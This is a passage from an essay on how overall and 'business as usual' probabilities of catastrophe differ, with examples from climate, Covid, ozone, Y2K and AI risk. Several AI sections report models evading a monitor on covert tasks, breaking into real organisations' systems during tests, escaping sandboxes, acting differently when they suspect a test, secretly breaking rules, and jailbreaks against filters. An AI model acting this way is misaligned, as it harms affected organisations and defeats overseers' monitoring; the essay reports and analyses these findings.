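The first concerns how much carbon people will emit. Climate scientists had used four emissions pathways for the century, and many of the direst predictions relied on the worst one, RCP 8.5. By 2024 the world was clearly not on that path and was heading somewhere between the lower two. Ord credited this to people's efforts.

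The second concerns climate sensitivity, roughly how many degrees of warming would follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. For about 40 years the likely range was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance that the value was even higher. Much of the existential risk came from that possibility. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has now narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, and considers it 95% likely that the value is below 5°C. Scientists found that the worst cases were less likely than they had feared, but the climate itself had not become less sensitive.

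The sensitivity finding lowers the risk on every emissions path, so it lowers both the business-as-usual and the overall probability. The emissions cuts made the world safer than it would otherwise have been, but they should lower a forecaster's overall probability only if they went further than the forecaster had expected. Ord's 2020 figures already allowed for a response, so if he had foreseen exactly these cuts, they would have given him no reason to change his overall figure for climate.

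Ord's two categories don't exactly match the two parts of the calculation. When researchers invent a better way to supervise AI, their actions lower the risk under most responses. A forecaster may also discover that a government was always keener on a treaty than it seemed, which is evidence about the chances.

For AI, Ord described three main changes since writing the book and called the overall picture "mixed":

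- Language models had replaced game-playing systems as the leading kind of AI. They weren't inherently agents, so the scenario in the book no longer applied directly, and they had read so much human writing that the difficulty was no longer teaching them about ethics but making them care. On the other hand, they needed so much computing power that once-cautious labs now depended on large companies that wanted products quickly.
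- The race had become worse. In 2023 it spread from specialist labs to Microsoft and Google, and Ord feared that these companies would make it harder for a lab to stop if its systems became too dangerous.
- Governments had begun to pay attention. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, and in 2023 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

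The change in technology mainly affects how dangerous AI is under any given response. The race and the new interest from governments mainly affect which response people should expect, and they have opposite effects. Ord gave no new probabilities, saying that the old ones were rounded and that none had moved very far. A figure could stay near one in ten because all three changes were small or because large ones cancelled out, and Ord didn't say how large each was. Some of the reassurance no longer holds, because companies have since turned language models into agents, as Ord thought they could.

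### Why the overall figure has no expected drift

In the treaty example as it stood at the start, the forecaster's overall probability is 20%. Suppose governments will decide next month whether to sign. The overall probability will fall to 10% if they sign and rise to 30% if they refuse. Each outcome has a 50% chance, so the average of next month's figure is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20%, the same as today's. The forecaster is certain the figure will change, but can't expect it to be lower or higher on average.

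Whatever the news is about, forecasters with consistent beliefs must expect their overall probability after hearing it to equal today's, on average. Once they hear the news, their new overall probability is their old conditional probability of catastrophe given that news. Today's overall probability is already the average of these conditional probabilities, each weighted by the chance of hearing that news. Someone who expects an average of 15% but gives a higher estimate today would have to lower that estimate to 15%.

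People often take this to mean that a forecaster can't predict which way an estimate will move, which Carlsmith called a misconception in a 2023 essay. If the treaty had an 80% chance, the overall probability would be 14%. It would then have an 80% chance of falling 4 points, to 10%, and a 20% chance of rising 16 points, to 30%. The expected change would be zero, even though the estimate would probably fall.

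Carlsmith also gives an example, from the researcher Katja Grace, of someone who should expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is now 8%. Most likely they will pass no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, then fall to zero when the waterfall turns out to be small. People who expect human-level AI to arrive, and think it carries only a small risk, may be in the same position.

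Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate of the risk will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If someone at 1% thought they were more than 50% likely to reach 2% or higher, the average of their possible future estimates would exceed their current one, even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case.

Carlsmith thought he had broken this kind of rule himself. His original estimate of 5% by 2070 included a 65% chance that people would build the relevant AI systems. It therefore implied a risk of less than 8% once those systems existed, yet he expected to be much more frightened than that when he actually saw one. He noticed that these two beliefs were inconsistent and concluded that 5% had been too low. This change fits neither of Ord's categories, since nobody had made AI more dangerous and Carlsmith needed no new evidence about it.

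### Baselines that move with policy

A business-as-usual probability can change predictably if "business as usual" means the policy in force when someone makes the estimate. In the treaty example, this figure is 30% today. If governments sign next month, the treaty becomes current policy and the figure falls to 10%. If they refuse, it stays at 30%. The forecaster should therefore expect it to fall to 20% on average, even though they have not become more optimistic about what will happen.

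The expected fall of 10 points equals the gap between the business-as-usual and overall probabilities, because the two are equal once governments have decided, and the overall one wasn't expected to change. By the same reasoning, someone who recalculated Ord's one in three every few years, each time assuming that effort stayed at its latest level, should expect the result to fall towards one in six. The estimates could fall for decades while everything went as Ord had expected in 2020, and journalists might still report each fall as encouraging.

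The drift can also go upwards. If a forecaster thinks companies will probably abandon some of their present safeguards, the risk under current policy will tend to rise as they do.

Putting a date on the baseline prevents this. "The risk under the policies of December 2026" stays at 30% after governments sign a treaty in January, because it now means the risk there would have been without the treaty. It changes only if someone learns more about the danger. A dated baseline is therefore better for comparing estimates over time, but a government choosing its next policy needs a current one, because it has to know what the policy would add to the existing treaty.

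Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a small example. It describes a test called LinuxArena, which measures how often a model can complete a covert task without being noticed by a second AI acting as a monitor. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in the year. But Anthropic had since switched to a stronger monitor. When each model faced the monitor of its own time, Mythos Preview succeeded in 15% of attempts, while Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% without reasoning first and 13.9% with it. Someone who followed only the danger under current safeguards would see a modest rise or even a slight fall, and might miss how much better the newer model was at avoiding detection.

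### Comparing two different figures

A person who compares an old estimate with a new one may be comparing different probabilities. Suppose a newspaper quotes the forecaster in the treaty example once in spring and once in autumn:

| Spring | Autumn | What readers see | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% without a treaty | 20% overall | Risk down by a third | Nothing |
| 20% overall | 30% without a treaty | Risk up by half | Nothing |
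| 30% without a treaty | 30% overall | No change | Governments have refused to sign |

In the first row, supporters of the negotiations might take the lower number as proof that the talks are working, although a treaty is no more likely than it was in spring. In the second, readers might think that AI has become more dangerous or that the talks are failing. The change in the third row is harder to notice because the printed number stays the same. The forecaster's overall probability has risen from 20% to 30%, but the newspaper printed the business-as-usual figure the first time.

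A remark by Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris shows how easily this could happen. In 2023 he gave a talk about how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon, and later regretted sounding so relaxed about the danger. He thought that if companies followed a plan like his and deployed transformative AI within ten years, there was a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover. He explained that this had come to seem low to him partly because he had once estimated the existential risk from AI to be far higher.

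Shlegeris's range of 10% to 20% is the risk under one plan, and he thought companies would probably do something riskier. His estimate for transformative AI arriving that soon, averaged over what companies might actually do, was therefore probably higher, so it would be misleading to report simply that his estimate had fallen to that range. He didn't say what the older number had assumed about companies' behaviour, or why it had come down, so readers can't tell from the remark how much he had changed his mind about the technology.

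He did mention one change in the chances, which was that since giving the talk he had become more hopeful that people could persuade companies to be much more careful than he had assumed. He thought that people worried about an AI takeover should perhaps aim for an overall risk of about 1%, for example by automating research and development with AI over a decade instead of a year. Someone who moved from the plan's 10–20% to this 1% would be describing a better plan for a technology that is as dangerous as before.

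### How an alarming incident can lower the overall risk

Bad news about AI can raise the business-as-usual probability and lower the overall one at the same time. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident. The forecaster in the original treaty example concludes that AI is harder to control than it seemed, and raises the risk from 30% to 36% without a treaty and from 10% to 12% with one. But the accident also frightens governments, and the chance of a treaty rises from 50% to 85%:

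P(C) = 0.85 × 0.12 + 0.15 × 0.36 = 0.102 + 0.054 = 0.156

The business-as-usual probability has risen by 6 points. The overall probability has fallen by 4.4 points, because the higher risks added 3.3 and the greater chance of a treaty removed 7.7. After the accident, one expert could truthfully say that AI looks more dangerous than before, and another that humanity's prospects have improved.

If such an accident would lower the overall probability, then a year without one must raise it, because a forecaster can't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. Suppose the forecaster had given the accident a 25% chance. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 20%, so a year without the accident would raise the overall probability to about 21.5%. It would rise because governments would be less likely to sign without the accident.

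The result depends on how strongly governments react. The new risks are 12% with a treaty and 36% without one, so the overall probability falls below 20% only if the chance of a treaty rises above two thirds. If that chance stayed at 50%, the overall probability would rise to 24%.

The response to Covid is a reason not to count on a strong reaction. In *The Precipice*, Ord expected people to unite against a clear and present danger, such as an asteroid visibly heading for Earth. In 2024 Ord wrote that people had united for a few months early in the pandemic, then divided along the usual national and political lines. Biosecurity specialists had predicted a panic followed by neglect, and had planned to protect their funding once the panic was over. But there was hardly any panic, and spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

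### Which part moved in 2026?

Several events in 2026 led people to say that the risk had risen or fallen. The US government's June order against Anthropic made some responses to AI more likely, since a government that had opposed regulating AI was now restricting it. The order was not evidence about how likely the models were to turn on people. It should lower the overall probability only if those responses would reduce the risk, and only for forecasters who hadn't already expected something similar. It also changed what "current policy" means, so business-as-usual estimates from May and July might rest on different assumptions about the government.

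The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, affected both parts of the calculation. Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Finding these past break-ins gave people a reason to raise their estimates of the risk, though it didn't make the world more dangerous. This is Ord's second category in reverse, a discovery that a risk had been higher all along.

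In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, and said that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. A company's estimate can rise just because it has become less confident in the same safety argument. Suppose a company is 99% sure that its argument is sound, and puts the risk at 0.1% if the argument is sound and 10% if it isn't. Its overall estimate is about 0.2%. If the incidents reduce its confidence to 95%, the estimate triples to about 0.6%.

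The change in the rating is a change in the first part of the calculation, the risk under a given response. The rating accounts for safeguards, unlike a business-as-usual figure that leaves out new or existing ones, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on claims that the company's precautions would probably prevent misaligned models from doing catastrophic harm. It also covers only Anthropic's models. A reader can't convert "low" into a probability for the whole world, or find out how much the safeguards contribute to the rating.

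In response to the July incident, Kokotajlo's group lowered its estimate of the chance of Plan D, the default race, from 30% to 20%. If those 10 points went to plans whose probability of catastrophe is 20 points lower on average, the overall probability would fall by 2 points. Anthropic had revised its view of the danger, while Kokotajlo had revised his view of the response, so they could agree entirely even though Anthropic's estimate rose and Kokotajlo's implied a fall. To find the net effect, one person would have to estimate both the danger and the response.

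Also in the summer, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then standard in its cybersecurity tests but no longer is. If later models harm fewer outsiders during testing, part of the improvement will come from changes in testing.

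### What Mythos 5.2's test results can show

The most encouraging number came with the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Opus 5.5 had already reduced the rate to 3.3%, so most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.2.

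If the result reflects how the model behaves outside tests, it lowers the risk under every response, including business as usual. It is not evidence about whether governments will sign a treaty or companies will slow down. The model's effect on the risk is harder to judge. METR (2026) found it substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable results, so it could probably do more damage when it did misbehave.

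The model also suspected more often that it was in a test. Anthropic had reviewers examine the model's internal activity in a separate set of behavioural tests, and in 43% of the transcripts they found signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, whether for better or worse.

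As a rough calculation, suppose the model never reaches outside the sandbox when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in 43% of the scenarios, its rate in the rest would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%, far below Mythos 5's 39%. For that rate to reach 39%, the model would have to suspect a test in about 92% of the scenarios. The 43% comes from different tests, so we can't tell from it which share is closer to the truth. Anthropic had already listed as a limitation of its August assessment that test awareness might be more common than it believes.

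Anthropic met the same difficulty in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, when it reproduced them in simulation with two other models. Both did harmful things much less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. Test results may overstate the danger in deployment if a model behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real, or understate it if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test.

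Anthropic kept its rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he also complains that such ratings ultimately depend on "vibes". A rating with so few levels can stay the same while the estimate behind it rises or falls considerably.

Even if the sandbox result is completely genuine, the drop from 39% to 3.1% doesn't mean that the risk of catastrophe fell by a similar proportion. Companies routinely try to fix faults they find, so many forecasters would have expected an improvement. Suppose a forecaster with an overall probability of 20% had thought an improvement 80% likely, and would have raised that probability to 28% if the new model had been as bad as Mythos 5. The 20% already allowed for most of the improvement, so the good result can lower it only to 18% (0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 28 = 20).

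## Can either probability be checked against what happens?

Suppose governments sign the treaty in the running example and the century ends without a catastrophe. The forecaster had put the risk at 30% without a treaty, 10% with one and 20% overall. Nobody can check the 30%, because it applies to a future in which governments didn't sign. We can check the other two figures only against this one outcome, and a safe century was likely under both, so it is weak evidence for either.

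We would learn very little from one safe century about which forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the overall risk of catastrophe this century at 20%, another puts it at 2%, and a reader thinks they are equally likely to be right. The first forecaster gives a safe century an 80% chance, and the second gives it 98%. If the century is safe, the reader should raise the second forecaster's chance of being right from 50% to 55% (0.98 ÷ 1.78). A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the first forecaster ten to one, but nobody could learn from it if it killed everyone.

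The outcome may also fail to show who is right when people disagree sharply about the danger. Carla thinks the risk is 60% without regulation and 5% with it. Dev thinks it is 5% either way. Both are sure that governments will regulate, so both give an overall probability of 5%. If governments regulate and nothing goes wrong, Carla will credit the regulation, while Dev will consider it a waste of money.

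People have had much the same argument about Covid, the ozone layer, the year-2000 computer bug and climate change, with better evidence in some cases than in others.

### The 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. The Imperial College London team used a computer model in which individuals infect each other at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. For this estimate, they assumed the "absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", which they called unlikely. This assumption rules out people staying at home out of fear, as well as lockdowns.

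The same report gave figures for other responses. These assume, like the 510,000, that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others.

| Response | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| None | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: sick people isolate, their households quarantine and the over-70s avoid contact for a few months | About 250,000 |
| Suppression: everyone keeps their distance whenever intensive-care cases pass a threshold, along with other measures | 8,700 to 98,000 over two years |

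Britain locked down a week after the report came out, so the condition attached to the 510,000 no longer held. Critics later compared that figure with the actual number of deaths anyway and called it a failed prediction. The suppression figures assume a policy closer to what Britain attempted. The United Kingdom recorded more than 150,000 Covid deaths in the first two years, so it would be fairer to complain that the suppression figures were too low. That comparison is also loose, because Britain didn't tighten and relax its rules at the model's thresholds, and new variants and vaccines changed the epidemic.

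Researchers can still check parts of the estimate of 510,000 deaths. It depends on how many people would catch the virus (81% of the population, in the model) and how many of those would die (0.9%). Researchers can measure the death rate among infected people wherever the virus has spread, whatever the government there has done. Ferguson and colleagues thought it could be between 0.4% and 1.4%, which would mean about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths if everything else in the model stayed the same. The 81% is much harder to check because people would have to carry on as normal during an epidemic.

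A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated 250,000 to 470,000 deaths in an unmitigated UK epidemic. The agreement between the two teams is some reassurance that neither had made a simple error, but two models can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption. There was also historical evidence from the 1918 influenza pandemic. Ferguson and colleagues note that American cities that acted early had lower mortality overall, and that infections rebounded once those cities lifted their controls.

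### The ozone layer without a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out these gases. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without that agreement. According to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*, two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

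Nobody will observe a world without the treaty, but there are good reasons to believe the simulation of it. Scientists had confirmed the link between CFCs and ozone loss with laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere, and chlorine destroys ozone in the same way with or without a treaty. They can therefore test the theory behind the simulation using observations made since the treaty was signed. Paul Newman, the study's lead author, told a scientific meeting that the harmful gases were declining as expected.

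Besides the chemistry, Newman and colleagues had to assume how fast CFC production would have grown, and they chose 3% a year. By the 2060s people would have been living under ultraviolet light about twice as strong as before, and it is hard to believe they would still have been making more CFCs every year. The simulation is strong evidence of what those emissions would have done to the ozone layer, but much weaker evidence that people would have kept emitting them.

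### The year-2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so people feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. Nobody could tell from the American experience alone whether the repairs had prevented a disaster or little would have gone wrong without them.

Other countries had done less to prepare. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported in September 1999 that a US Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries. These countries also avoided serious disruption. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) calls the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising", and says most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and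 Russia had spent less per head than the United States.

The committee gave reasons why this didn't show that the repairs were unnecessary. Countries that started late could use tools and experience from those that started early, and multinational companies repaired their own systems around the world. Some organisations set their clocks back, while others switched to manual operation and kept extra staff on standby. Many of these countries also depended less on computers.

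Some failures abroad also went unreported. The committee counted 32 countries that had listed no incidents on the official international website, even though reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that people had kept quiet or denied problems out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News.

The comparison is therefore between a large effort and a smaller one that relied partly on others' work. It gives some reason to think that the last few billion dollars spent in the United States achieved little, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody anywhere had repaired anything.

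A narrower forecast got a much better test. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and lifts, would fail. Tests later in 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Engineers could run these tests before the new year by setting a chip's clock forward.

The committee still judged the spending justified, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. It had spent nearly two years urging people to make the repairs, so it was hardly neutral. Slate complained in 2009 that the committee had avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent, and that nobody else had looked into it since.

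### A climate scenario called "business as usual"

RCP8.5, the worst of the four emissions pathways that Ord discussed, dates from around 2010 and assumes no climate policy and an enormous expansion of coal. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* that some research papers called it "business as usual", a label that suggested it was the likely result if society took no action.

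RCP8.5 was a pessimistic scenario even for a world without climate policy. Its emissions were near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios that researchers had published. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) points out that nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so this ranking doesn't mean there was a 10% chance of exceeding RCP8.5's emissions. The label "business as usual" led some readers to mistake RCP8.5 for a forecast of what would happen, and others to mistake it for the most likely outcome if governments did nothing.

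In *Emissions*, a January 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. The NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but found the point "not very substantive". Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected more strongly and noted that Hausfather had recently argued for about 3°C of warming under business as usual, compared with the 3°C to 5°C that people typically cited.

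The most detailed defence came that August, when Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) found in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the pathway. They also argued that RCP8.5 was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and that planners care more about those decades than about 2100.

But a running total changes slowly, so it can stay close to a pathway for years after annual emissions diverge from it. Annual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and then flattened. According to McSweeney and colleagues, they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways, over the past decade.

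In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the design of a new set of scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and called emissions as high as those of RCP8.5's successor "implausible". President Trump posted that the old projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He was treating a scenario that assumed no climate policy as a failed prediction about a world that has some climate policy.

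Two of the scientists behind the new set explain the change differently. Chris Smith says RCP8.5 was plausible in 2010 and that people have since made it implausible by cutting emissions below that path. Detlef van Vuuren says RCP8.5 was never likely. Both could be right, since a future can be plausible without being likely.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimates that warming by 2100 would be about 1.7°C lower under today's policies than under RCP8.5's successor. He attributes around 0.7°C of this difference to real progress and the rest to a starting point that was never particularly likely.

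That split can only be estimated, because annual measurements show that the world left the RCP8.5 path but not where it would have gone without any climate policy. Solar panels, for example, have become very cheap. If government subsidies caused this, the panels' effect on emissions counts as progress. If the panels would have become cheap anyway, the no-policy scenario was wrong to assume so much coal.

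The new scenarios have plainer names, from "Very Low" to "High", and none of them assumes a world without climate policy. "Medium" assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025, and leads to about 2.9°C of warming by 2100. "High" assumes that governments abandon some current policies, and leads to about 3.3°C. Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities, and they warn that "High" is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference. The political scientist Roger Pielke quotes this warning and is sure that some people will ignore it. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was reasonable to criticise how often people had read RCP8.5 as business as usual.

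### What could test a no-response forecast for AI?

The ozone simulation is convincing because the theory behind it also makes correct predictions about the world with the treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no such well-tested theory exists for AI catastrophe.

A comparison group that didn't act would help, as it did with the cities of 1918, but a worldwide AI catastrophe wouldn't leave one. For smaller harms, researchers could compare countries with strict AI laws to countries with none. That comparison would have the same problem as with the year-2000 bug, because a country with no AI law still uses models that companies have trained to satisfy laws elsewhere. The strict countries might also look worse in the figures if their laws require companies to report accidents that would go unrecorded in other places.

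Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by testing the same model with and without a safety measure. In early 2025, Anthropic tried 10,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without extra protection, 86% worked. With classifiers, separate AI filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, 4.4% did. Later that year, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider rules against deception before acting. In their tests, how often it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%.

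These experiments test a no-response forecast for one model in one setting. Someone who predicted that most of the jailbreaks would work on the unprotected model could have learned within days that they were right.

Laboratory tests of a safety measure don't establish the risk for a whole society, because people outside the laboratory react to the measure. Attackers look for new methods. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its filters in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge within about a week. People who fail can also switch to another company's model without such filters.

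A company may also take more risks once it has a good filter. Suppose that without one it would have faced 1,000 attempts at misuse, of which 860 would have worked. If the filter makes it confident enough to release the model far more widely, and it then faces 20,000 attempts, about 880 will work. The harm is then slightly greater than it would have been without the filter, even though the filter is as good as the test showed.

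After the training, o3 also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may account for part of the improvement.

Forecasters can also say in advance what they expect to see before any catastrophe, as the experts on embedded chips did. Someone who puts the risk at 60% if safety efforts stay as they are could add how many serious accidents they expect in the next two years on that assumption. If efforts stay roughly the same and far fewer accidents happen, the 60% becomes less believable. But the forecaster has to explain why accidents would come before a catastrophe. A person who expects AI systems to behave well until they are strong enough to take over would predict few accidents, so two quiet years would not count against that view.

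The Delphi study's forecasts can be tested this way in September 2030, when their five-year period ends. The experts' average probabilities imply at least 2.1 catastrophes across the 24 risks under business as usual and at least 1.2 with pragmatic mitigations. Both minimums are calculated from the lowest probabilities the experts gave. If no catastrophes had happened by then, that would be some reason to think the experts were too pessimistic. But the two numbers are too close for a single count of catastrophes to show whether mitigations had helped.

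### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasting platforms usually cancel a conditional question if its condition isn't met. Suppose a platform asks for the probability of an AI accident costing more than $1 billion by 2030 if Congress requires licences for the largest models, and the probability if it doesn't. One of these questions will be cancelled. A forecaster might answer 10% and 25%, which implies that licences would lower the risk by 15 percentage points. Congress needs to know that difference, but the platform can never score it, because that would require seeing what happens both with and without licences.

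Forecasts that assume an ambitious policy will be adopted are the hardest to check. If each of 100 such policies has a 5% chance of adoption, a platform can expect to score only about five of the 100 forecasts. Forecasters who care about their record have little reason to think hard about a question that will probably never be scored, and a wild answer won't hurt them unless the policy is adopted.

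The few forecasts that get scored may also mislead, because governments often act only after a frightening accident. A forecaster could correctly predict how often accidents follow licensing laws without knowing whether the laws prevent any.

Platforms can score forecasts for both conditions when many governments consider a policy separately. For example, 20 American states might require safety inspections while 30 didn't, although the two groups of states would differ in other ways. A regulator with enough inspectors for only half the companies could avoid most such differences by randomly choosing which ones to inspect. That would work for accidents at single companies, but not for an international treaty, which governments either sign or don't, or for an AI takeover, which would affect inspected and uninspected companies alike.

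The overall probability depends partly on how likely each response is, and forecasts of responses can be checked sooner. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's group gave its Plan A an 18% chance, and people will be able to see whether governments adopt something like it long before anyone knows whether AI has caused a catastrophe. One such forecast proves little, but governments make decisions about AI every month, so someone who made dozens of forecasts about export controls, release restrictions and international agreements would soon have a record that others could check. A good record would be a reason to trust that person's judgement about what people will do, but not about how dangerous AI is if they do nothing.
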